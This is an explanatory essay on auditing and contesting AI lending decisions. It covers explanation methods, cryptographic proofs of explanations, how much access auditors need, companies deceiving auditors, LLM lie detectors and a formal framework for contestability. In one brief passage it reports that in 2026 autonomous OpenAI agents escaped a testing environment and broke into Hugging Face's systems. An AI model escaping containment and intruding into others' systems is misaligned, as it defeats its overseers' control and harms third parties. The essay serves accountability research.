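Bordt and colleagues doubt that checking explanations is worth the effort. To find out whether the explanations relate to the model, an examiner must be able to query it with invented applicants and see the decision and explanation each would receive. But with that access, she can ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. She can enter the same loan applicant once as a man and once as a woman, or measure approval rates on data she has chosen herself. If she cannot query the model, she has little to compare the explanations with. The source code and training data would let her check that a bank ran an explanation method such as SHAP properly, but not that it was the right method.

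This argument is convincing for an auditor who wants to know how a model treats different groups. The provider has no reason to choose explanations that reveal discrimination, and the auditor can measure it with a direct test. Explanations might still save the auditor work. In the experiments in *XAudit* (2022), they considerably reduced the average number of queries an audit needed, which would help if the provider limits queries. But this saving depends on the explanations being correct, and *XAudit* leaves incorrect explanations to future research.

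The argument is weaker when the explanations are in dispute. A refusal letter is the lender's claim to a customer, and the law often requires it to be true. An auditor with query access can test that claim by changing the factors listed in the letter, as the FinRegLab study did. A regulator could then act against false letters even if the model is lawful.

An auditor's queries also cannot replace the explanation for a loan applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payment. An auditor could send a million queries without finding that mistake, because the model treats missed payments exactly as the bank intended. Only the applicant knows that she paid on time, and she needs an explanation to learn that the entry mattered. An auditor with query access mostly doesn't need explanations as evidence about the model. The auditor's job is instead to make sure that the explanations people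 receive are true.

### Sealing the model and proving the explanation

The applicant usually cannot query the bank's model, and the bank does not want to reveal it. Cryptography offers a way to check an explanation anyway. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for LIME, using a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof.

To make a commitment, the bank computes a short string from its model's weights and publishes it. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank cannot find different weights that produce the same string. If the bank secretly changes the model later, the new weights will not match the published string.

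A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend puts both balls behind his back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Someone who sees the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is guessing has a 50% chance each time and less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. After enough rounds, the friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

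In ExpProof, the secret is the model's weights. The statement is that the sealed model produced this decision, and that the stated version of LIME produced this explanation from it. The process has six steps:

1. Before any customer applies, the bank publishes a commitment to its weights and another to a secret random number. The general structure of the model is public. The settings for LIME are either public or also under a commitment.
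2. The applicant submits her data and a random number of her own.
3. The bank runs the model on her data and gets a decision.
4. The bank combines the two random numbers to generate the made-up applicants that LIME needs, 300 of them in the main experiments. It had to fix its own number before it saw hers, so it cannot pick a convenient sample.
5. The bank runs the model on all 300, fits LIME's weighted sum and reports the five inputs with the largest weights.
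6. The bank sends the decision, the explanation and a proof that it followed these steps. The applicant's software checks the proof against the published commitments.

The fifth step is expensive to prove, because LIME searches for the weighted sum with the smallest error, and repeating that search inside a proof would be slow. Yadav and colleagues avoid this with a standard result from optimisation. Alongside its solution, the bank supplies numbers from which anyone can calculate a floor that the error of no possible solution can go below. If

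error of the reported solution − floor ≤ ε

then the reported solution is also within ε of the best one. The proof only has to confirm this small gap.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on census data with 14 inputs per person, credit card data with 23 and the German Credit data with 20. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests of five or six trees. They also tested BorderLIME, a version that first looks for the nearest case with the opposite result and explains the model there. This helps people far from the approval threshold, because otherwise all the made-up applicants might get the same result as they did. The table gives average results for the version Yadav and colleagues consider most practical.

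| Model | Method | Time to create the proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | LIME | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 10.4 KB |
| Neural network | BorderLIME | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds | 18.3 KB |
| Random forest | LIME | 2.02 minutes | 0.14 seconds | 16.2 KB |
| Random forest | BorderLIME | 8.46 minutes | 0.44 seconds | 17.25 KB |

The bank does nearly all the computation, on a server with 64 processors, and an applicant could check the result almost instantly. Each explanation takes a few minutes, which is acceptable when a customer disputes a refusal. However, the neural networks in the experiments have only a few hundred weights, and a real lender's model may be far larger. The bank must prove more than 300 runs of the model for each explanation, so the computation would increase with the size of the model, but the experiments do not show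 how fast. The bank also has to round the neural network's weights to four decimal places, which made the predictions about 1% less accurate.

### What the proof leaves out

Under ExpProof, a company cryptographically commits to a model before using it, then proves that each explanation it gives was computed from that model. This prevents the company from switching models for each person, but it can still commit to a bad model.

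Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank can train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations. A proof of the explanation does not reveal such training. The bank would also have to prove how it trained the model, and other researchers are working on such proofs.

The proof also does not show that LIME and its settings were good choices. The width of the neighbourhood alone can decide whether income or debt ranks first in an explanation, and a bank could test many widths on past customers before committing to one. But it would then have to use that width for everyone, and a width that hides an awkward reason in one dispute might reveal one in the next. The commitment therefore removes some of the bank's freedom, even if the bank chooses the width.

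The check also passes when the input data are false, so the applicant with the misfiled payment would receive a valid proof with her refusal. The system could still help her find the mistake, because her software needs every input to check the proof. In the experiments the customer supplies the inputs, but a lender that takes most of them from its own files would have to show them to her.

The proof covers only what the model does. If an employee can overrule the model, or if a bank applies its own threshold to a credit agency's score, the applicant needs separate evidence about that step.

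Courts may find the commitment more useful than the proof, because it helps an expert check that she has the version of the model that made the disputed decision. If the bank published a dated commitment at the time, she can recompute the commitment from the weights, check that it matches the published one, and rerun the decision. This needs no zero-knowledge proof, costs the bank almost nothing, and should work for large models too.

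### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor backed by a court or regulator may be able to demand more than a proof. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, she can send queries and see the outputs. With white-box access, she can also inspect the model's weights and intermediate calculations. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, data, documentation and internal test results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds more detailed items, such as earlier versions of a model, tools for monitoring it in use and internal documents about who is responsible for what. For a bank's credit model, the three levels might work like this:

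| Access | What the auditor can do | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Change one input at a time, and compare approval rates between groups | Whether customers get the same answers as she does |
| Model internals | Check the weights against a commitment, and trace how an input affected a result | Why the bank chose this model and these data |
| Training data and documents | Find faulty data, and faults that the bank already knew about | Anything that the bank never recorded or has deleted |

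Outside researchers often have only query access, while a company's own teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). Researchers disagree about whether query access is enough. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls it the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the specific system with less risk to the owner than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) considers it too little.

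An experiment published in November 2026 suggests that the access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor is looking for. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models and then trained simulated auditors to estimate how differently each model treated two groups. Seeing the models' internals reduced the auditors' average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Increasing queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided the auditor had enough computing capacity to use them. This makes sense because the auditors were estimating a difference in the models' outputs. A bank that refuses to show its model's weights could therefore compensate by allowing more queries, at least in an audit of this kind.

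Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, suggest that courts settle disputes over access by allowing substitutes. A company that considers its code too sensitive to share might instead offer supervised tests, usage logs or internal test results. They want judges to start from what a litigant needs to prove and ask which combination of access would let her prove it. At present, they argue, she often has to show why she needs access but can't do so without already having it.

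Substitution has limits, as the example of DNA software shows. When experts examined the code of FST, a program used in criminal cases, they found that it left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA. This omission could make a defendant look more likely to be guilty than he was. The description of the method did not mention it, so a defendant who received only the description would have had no reason to ask about it. A New Jersey court relied on this discovery when it ordered access to the code of a similar program, TrueAllele, but Cen and colleagues found that courts refused such access in 21 of 24 disputes about TrueAllele.

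### When the provider lies to the auditor

An auditor who sends queries assumes that customers get the same answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens if a company gives the auditor different answers from the ones it gives customers. This is easier if the company knows when the audit will happen, as it usually does.

One proposal is for the auditor to collect cases whose right answers she already knows. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of the 500 men and 40% of the 500 women in her sample. To make the rates equal, the lender changes 100 of the women's answers from no to yes. If its model is right 90% of the time and the lender picks the women at random, about 90 of these changes make a right answer wrong, and about ten make a wrong answer right. The sample's error rate rises from 10% to 18%. If honest models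 for this task are wrong in 9 to 12% of cases, the auditor has good reason to be suspicious.

The auditor must keep her test cases secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows exactly which answers the auditor would find plausible can always produce a set of answers that looks both fair and honest. Public test data is therefore a poor choice for auditing an uncooperative company.

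Even secret test cases often fail to expose the company. The researchers simulated audits using US census data on employment and photographs of celebrities, and found that companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. They varied the number of test cases from 100 to 5,000, and the difference a company could hide shrank to zero in only one of the four settings they report, where the model had to recognise whether a person was smiling. That task is easy, so an honest company's model makes few mistakes and false answers stand out. Loan defaults are much harder to predict, so a dishonest lender could probably hide more.

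Access to a model's internals helps auditors more than extra queries when a developer receives a query about one person but reports the model's answer for somebody else. Goyal and colleagues tested this manipulation and measured detection on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means telling honest and false answers apart perfectly. Auditors who saw only a yes or no stayed at about 0.5, however many queries they sent. With the model's raw score and all its internal layers, the average rose to roughly 0.7, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to prove that a particular answer is false. The test models had only five inputs, and a determined developer could try to fake the internals too.

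The same study tested lie detectors for large language models, which could matter when such a model writes its own reasons for a decision. With full access and the most data, the detectors reached 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from, but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. A company could therefore advertise a high detection rate for a tool that misses many of the lies its model tells. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) points out that raw access does not by itself provide usable evidence. An auditor who presents thousands of internal values has to show why they bear on the case.

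Customers can provide a simpler check. In lending, every refused customer has an answer that the company has not manipulated. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider it unrealistic for an auditor to have such answers, which seems too pessimistic for lending. An auditor could collect decisions from volunteers, along with the data the lender used, and enter the same data during the audit. If the lender approves someone it previously refused, it has to show that it has since changed its model or explain the difference. The lender could recognise these people if it keeps a list of past applicants, so the auditor should also enter profiles that differ from theirs in minor details.

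Commitments and proofs would make the deception even harder. If the lender had to prove that every customer's decision and every answer to the auditor came from the same sealed model, it could not use a fairer model just for audits. It also could not answer a query about one person with the result for another, because the proof is tied to the input. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues object that such methods need the company's cooperation and that companies have yet to adopt them. A dishonest lender is unlikely to volunteer such proofs, so a regulator would have to require them.

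Companies can also restrict an audit without giving any false answers. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

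An auditor who works on the provider's computers also risks losing her evidence. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI provided two virtual machines on which the newspapers could search its training data. Cen and colleagues report that the newspapers' programs and search results on one of them disappeared partway through. The Times blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI said that the newspapers had mishandled the machine. The Times said it had spent more than 150 hours gathering the evidence. An auditor in this position should insist on keeping her own copy of every query and result outside the provider's systems. If the data are too sensitive for that, a court or regulator could hold the copy.

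## A 2026 framework for the evidence that can overturn a decision

A cryptographic proof can show the refused loan applicant that the reasons in her letter come from the bank's real model, but not that the refusal was right. In May 2026, Freiesleben and colleagues proposed a formal account of the evidence that should make a bank reverse its decision. Their paper won a Best Paper Award at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, according to MCML's *Best Paper Award at AIES 2026 for Work on Algorithmic Contestability* (2026).

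The framework holds the bank to its own lending principles, so the applicant doesn't have to convince it of a new idea of fairness.

### Three decisions about one applicant

Suppose the bank replaces its table of points with a trained model that estimates each applicant's probability of repaying, and lends if the estimate is above 80%. The applicant's file still contains another customer's missed payment, and the model puts her at 72%. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish three decisions:

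normatively correct decision: lend if y = 1

epistemically correct decision: lend if p(x) > τ

actual decision: lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here y is 1 if she would repay and 0 if she would not. Her true data are x, and p(x) is the real probability that someone with those data repays. The threshold τ is 80%. The data on file are x̃, and p̂ is the model's estimate.

| Decision | What it depends on | Result for the applicant |
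|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | Whether she would in fact repay | She would, so lend |
| Epistemically correct | How likely people with her true data are to repay | 84%, so lend |
| Actual | What the model estimates from her file | 72%, so refuse |

The threshold reflects how much risk of error the bank accepts. A borrower with a 95% chance of repaying may lose her job and default, so even a perfect estimate sometimes leads to a normatively wrong decision. The bank also never learns whether someone it refused would have repaid, and it can only estimate p(x) from past borrowers. An applicant therefore has to argue from evidence about whether she would repay and about the true value of p(x), neither of which anyone can observe directly.

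### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues rank challenges by what they establish.

| Level | What the applicant has shown | Enough to reverse the refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether she would repay | Yes |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true data justify a loan at the bank's own threshold | Yes |
| Somewhere contestability | The bank decides wrongly about some case very similar to hers | No |
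| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for some case very similar to hers | No |

If an applicant's file is accurate, epistemic contestability implies somewhere contestability, which implies somewhere inaccuracy. No similar implication holds between the top two levels, because a bank can misread an applicant's data and still, by luck, refuse someone who would have defaulted.

Almost every model makes mistakes somewhere, which is why the lower two levels carry so little weight.

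### Why explanations reveal only a nearby error

In a 2017 article, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the best-known case for using counterfactuals to contest decisions. They argue, in a passage quoted by Huang and Grote, that people can use information about the key variables behind a decision to exercise their right to contest it. Freiesleben and colleagues object that Wachter and colleagues do not say in the article when such a challenge should succeed.

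They tested the most favourable form of the idea, which combines explanations with common-sense rules and assumes that the rules are correct. On the German Credit data, one of their models refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted her if she had asked for 1,382. According to LIME, a larger loan also counted in her favour. That looks absurd, and she might expect it to overturn the refusal.

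She would argue that two such similar requests deserve the same answer. If so, exactly one of the two answers is wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which. The bank may have been right to refuse her and wrong to accept the larger request.

Freiesleben and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model, whose numbers are slightly changed here. Applicants' true chances of repaying range from 0 to 100%, and the bank should lend to those above 50%. Its faulty model approves everyone between 25% and 75%. It refuses an applicant at 20% and would accept her at 26%. The counterfactual reveals a real mistake, which is that the model approves people at 26%, but that mistake benefits them and not her.

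LIME can reveal even less. Above 50%, the same model's estimate falls as the true chance of repaying rises. For an applicant at 60%, LIME correctly shows that a factor that should help her counts against her. Yet the model correctly approves everyone between 50% and 70%, so all its decisions near her are right even though its estimates are wrong. Such a conflict proves an inaccuracy only if LIME's simple formula fits the model closely enough. The formula's average squared error must be smaller than the variance of the factor's own weighted contribution, and the made-up applicants' inputs must vary independently.

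Anchors, a third explanation method, searches for conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision about similar people. For example, it might report that the bank refuses almost everyone similar to the applicant if they want a loan for more than 31 months. She might respond with her own rule, such as that people with large savings deserve a loan of any length. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that this conflict, too, shows only an error in cases similar to hers.

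The paper's argument is weaker here. By its own definition, a valid rule of this kind gives sufficient grounds for a loan. If the applicant has large savings and the rule is valid, the refusal is wrong, and she doesn't need Anchors to prove it. The paper's counterexample avoids this result by using a person the rule doesn't cover. In practice, the hard part for the applicant would be convincing the bank that the rule is valid. For instance, people often think a high salary is enough for a loan, but heavy debt or an unstable job can outweigh it.

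The loan of 1,344 also comes from an unusually poor model. Freiesleben and colleagues let a decision tree grow without limit, and it was right for 68% of the test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right for about 70%. A well-tested model will probably produce fewer absurdities, so an applicant who sees them has some reason to doubt the whole model.

Much also depends on what the applicant has to achieve. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision, and they require only enough to start a review for contestability. By that standard, a bank that prefers a larger loan to a smaller one should at least have to review the file. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point, so they disagree with Huang and Grote less about counterfactuals than about what counts as a successful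 challenge.

### Incorrect data

The applicant's simplest argument is that the missed payment is not hers. She proves it with her bank statements, the bank reruns its model without the entry, and the estimate rises from 72% to 84%. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the decision is then epistemically contestable, provided the model is right about people whose data are correct. The bank can hardly dispute this condition without questioning the model it relies on for everyone else.

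She needs the bank to show her the data it used and tell her what the model would have estimated from the corrected data. Freiesleben and colleagues call the latter "what-if access" and would limit it to a few relevant inputs that she chooses. Without it, she might prove the error and still not know whether it affected the decision. If the corrected estimate had been 78%, the bank could have acknowledged the error and still refused her.

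Huang and Grote propose that banks confirm the record with each applicant directly. They say this would catch any error, which is too optimistic. An applicant will notice if the record wrongly lists a missed payment, but she may not notice an error in a figure that the bank calculated from her data. Some entries, such as a self-employed person's monthly income, also have no clearly correct value.

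### Evidence the model never considered

In the earlier case where the missed payment is hers but the bank's payment system caused it, the file is accurate. The 72% estimate is right for what the file contains, but the file leaves out why the payment was missed.

Imagine that the bank has records of 1,000 past borrowers with files like hers:

| Reason for the missed payment | Borrowers | Repaid | Share |
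|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's system was down | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Any other reason | 800 | 540 | 67.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 720 | 72% |

With the reason included, her probability is 90%, and the bank should lend. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They draw on a principle from the philosophy of knowledge that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence available to them. A professor who suspects a student of cheating would look at the student's drafts and handwritten notes, and a bank should be just as willing to consider evidence its model left out.

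An example from Huang and Grote fits the same category. A model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But in the example he also has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his body tends to have too much iron. The general pattern is sound, but he has a specific reason to think it doesn't apply to him.

In reality, the bank has probably never recorded why people missed payments, so nobody can produce the table. The applicant then has to persuade an employee that a system failure is weak evidence about her reliability. Freiesleben and colleagues think a bank should be most open to new evidence when its model performs poorly or is very uncertain about the person.

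The framework also includes a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a bank lends only to people with at least an 80% chance of repaying, and 200 applicants have identical files. Of these, 170 would repay, which is 85%, so the bank lends to all of them and is wrong about 30. New evidence then splits the applicants into two groups of 100, with 95 who would repay in one and 75 in the other. The bank now refuses everyone in the second group, including 75 who would have repaid, and lends to everyone in the first, including five who default. It is wrong about 80 people instead of 30.

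This is sensible for a bank with a threshold of 80%, which implies that it considers a default four times as bad as losing a good customer. With that weighting, the harm falls from 120 units to 95. More evidence serves the bank's aims, but it can deny loans to more people who would have repaid. An applicant whose own evidence lifts her above the threshold still has just as strong a case, but the bank can use the same principle to bring in new evidence against her.

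### Models that disagree about her

Finally, suppose the missed payment is hers and she has no excuse. She can still ask whether an equally good model would have given her the loan. Developers make many choices when they train a model. Some reflect knowledge of lending, some are conventions, and some are arbitrary, such as the random numbers used to start training. Different choices can produce equally accurate models that disagree about individual people, which is called predictive multiplicity.

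Say the bank trains 100 models by the same procedure and on the same data, and all meet its standard of accuracy. Of these, 62 refuse her and 38 would lend. If lending is the correct decision, 62 models are wrong about her. If refusing is correct, 38 are. Either way, at least 38% are wrong, which gives the general rule that Freiesleben and colleagues prove:

share of models that are wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share that lend, share that refuse)

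It assumes her data are correct. Disagreement tends to be high when all the estimates lie close to the threshold, or when they are spread far above and below it.

Freiesleben and colleagues do not say how many models must disagree before the bank has to give way, and their formula is a poor guide to the number. It uses the smaller share of models, whether those models would lend or refuse. An applicant to whom 90 of the 100 models would lend therefore gets the same figure as one whom 90 would refuse, although the first applicant has a much stronger case. The formula measures how often the bank's procedure produces a model that is wrong about her, not how likely this refusal is to be wrong. If refusing her is correct, the bank's model is right and the 38 that would lend to her are wrong. She should therefore ask what share of the models would lend.

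Even that share doesn't determine what the bank should do. If the bank reverses every refusal that would be an approval under another model and keeps all its approvals, it will take on more defaults than it chose to accept. It could instead average the 100 estimates and lend if the average is above 80%. Her result would then depend much less on which model the bank happened to pick.

Who trains the rival models matters just as much. A bank that changes only the random starting numbers will probably find little disagreement, while an expert working for the applicant could train thousands of models until one approves her. Freiesleben and colleagues want a random sample of plausible, accurate models, drawn without regard to the applicant's data. This stops her expert from searching for a convenient model, but the bank could still describe its procedure so narrowly that every model comes out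 nearly the same, or claim that its own model is slightly better than the rest. A regulator could require the bank to record, before any complaint, which choices it considered reasonable, and could have an auditor draw the sample.

The sample also has to be large enough. If half of all possible models would lend and the bank trains only two, the smaller share will be 25% on average instead of 50%. Agreement also doesn't prove that a refusal is right, because models trained on the same past borrowers can all be wrong about a kind of person the bank has rarely lent to.

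### When the bank holds all the data

All of this assumes that the bank wants to apply its principles correctly. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, and leave open who should provide the evidence and mediate in those cases.

The framework's three kinds of evidence differ in how well an applicant could use them against a hostile bank. Evidence of incorrect data is the most robust, because she can prove the error from her own papers and needs only her file and one new run of the model from the bank. With overruling evidence, she knows the facts, but the bank has the repayment records that would show how much they matter. For predictive multiplicity, she depends on the bank for the data, the training procedure and the accuracy standard, so without an auditor she has little more than the bank's word.

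Huang and Grote assume an adversarial relationship. They worry about "explanation hacking", Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's term for picking the explanations that serve the decision maker. Their remedy, which resembles what-if access, would let people put their own questions to the model a limited number of times, so the bank would no longer choose the explanation. The number is limited because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private information from it.

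A limited number of queries is only useful to someone who knows what to ask. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected after personality tests. He may not have realised that his condition could affect his results. Huang and Grote therefore want case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge to help people choose their questions, though they admit this would be expensive. A case worker paid by the bank would also have a conflict of interest, so the funding should come from another source.

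### Discrimination and unjust rules

Suppose the model gives the applicant 72% but would give a man with otherwise identical data 83%. If women with her data have repaid the bank less often than such men, the refusal is epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues recognize that past discrimination can produce such patterns. They leave ethical objections aside because research on fairness already covers them, but note that people can raise both epistemic and ethical objections in practice.

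This gap is serious for an opposing party, and counterfactuals fill part of it. The applicant now complains that the bank's answer depended on her sex, rather than that the bank predicted badly. The counterfactual "a man with your data would have received the loan" is direct evidence of that. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on such a statement even if sex was not the main reason, or if a smaller change to another factor would also have reversed the decision.

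Finding the right counterfactual can take many attempts. A model might reject a Black woman and also reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With three forbidden characteristics there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. If none of these changes the decision, that still doesn't prove the bank didn't discriminate, because other inputs can act as proxies for a characteristic. Some counterfactuals also need supporting facts. For example, Behm would have had to show that his illness caused the low test score and that it had little bearing on the job.

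The framework is harder to use against an unjust rule. A student can't use it to argue that her school should allow AI in exams, nor can a borrower use it to argue that a threshold of 80% is too strict. The bank might also say that its real principle is to lend to profitable customers, and that someone who always repays early earns it too little interest. Proof that the borrower would repay would then not overturn the refusal. The framework works best where the decision maker has published its policy and cannot redefine it during the dispute.

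As Freiesleben and colleagues describe it, the older framework of Henin and Le Métayer (2021) lets people contest a decision by appealing to norms and justifications, and its interactive tool, Algocate, generates evidence for and against the decision. The norms could include one against using sex as a factor in the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues call the idea sound but hard to apply, because someone must first write all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments. This objection is strong for a bank's model but weaker for a program like Spain's BOSCO, which applies conditions already written in law.

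In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical explanations of credit scores often give consumers nothing they can act on, and that only a justification of the decision can fulfil the right to an explanation. A bank would then have to defend its rule as well as describe it. An applicant would still need her data and a way to test the model, since a bank can justify a refusal convincingly even when the refusal is based on another customer's missed payment.

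### Contestation as a procedure

Alfrink and colleagues (2023), quoted by Huang and Grote, define contestability by what happens after someone complains. In their definition, it protects people against fallible, unaccountable, illegitimate and unjust decisions through human intervention, as part of a "procedural relationship between decision-subjects and human controllers". Huang and Grote prefer their own narrower definition because the information that justifies using a model on a whole population can differ from the information one person needs to challenge her result.

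*Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) gives a broad formal definition of contestability, which covers both measures built into a system from the start and measures that apply after a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues say that this definition combines risk analysis, accountability and reversal, whereas their own concerns only reversal. They cite Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) for the view that disagreement about the goals of contestability makes it hard to put into practice.

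The narrow definitions make it possible to prove what a piece of evidence establishes, but even a perfect proof has little value if nobody has to read it. Abiri requires accessible ways to complain, impartial review and effective redress. Reviewers would need access to the evidence and would work to published timelines, and their remedies would correct the rule as well as the individual result. This partly answers who should mediate when the bank is hostile, and it gives people somewhere to take complaints about the rule.

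Even with a prompt hearing before an impartial reviewer, an innocent Uber driver could still have lost if the reviewer saw only the software's alarm. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues used the example of a system that detects illegal holiday rentals to study what information and procedures people need to contest a decision.

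### What EU law already lets people demand

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) examined what European law requires of explanations. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) reports that a later systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to bridge law and explainable AI fails to do so. The review summarises the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* as information that is "useful, relevant, important and easily understandable". An applicant could receive an explanation that most people would describe in those words and still have no evidence that the refusal was wrong.

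Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already supports demands for all the evidence in their framework. They read the right to an explanation as covering anything that helps a person understand the decision, not only the output of methods such as LIME. They also rely on Recital 71, which calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for measures to correct inaccurate data and reduce errors. Recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but don't create duties by themselves, so some of these demands have stronger legal support than others.

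| What the applicant wants | Legal basis | How strong the claim looks |
|---|---|---|
| Her data, and correction of mistakes | Rights of access and correction, supported by Recital 71 | Strong |
| To submit further evidence | The right to express her point of view under Article 22(3) | Strong, but the provision does not say how much weight the bank must give the evidence |
| The model's answers to changed inputs | A broad reading of the right to an explanation | Plausible, since the CJEU suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result, but it did not say that she may choose the changes |
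| The share of equally good models that disagree | The same broad reading, supported by Recital 71 | Weak so far |

The last claim faces two obstacles. First, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA cases that the GDPR gives no right to information about how scientifically sound a scoring model is. An applicant could reply that she is asking how stable her own result is, not whether the model is good in general. Second, the right of access normally concerns information that an organisation already has, and the bank would have to train 100 models to answer her.

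Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge the cost of training many models that all meet standards of fairness and accountability. Banks would also risk exposing trade secrets through what-if access and would have to answer every new piece of evidence. They respond that the right to contest means little without this evidence, and that a decision maker who cannot provide enough of it should perhaps not automate the decision. Their argument is persuasive for data and corrected runs of the model, which cost very little to provide. For predictive multiplicity, a bank could spread the cost by training the models once, when it introduces its system, and running every disputed application through all of them.
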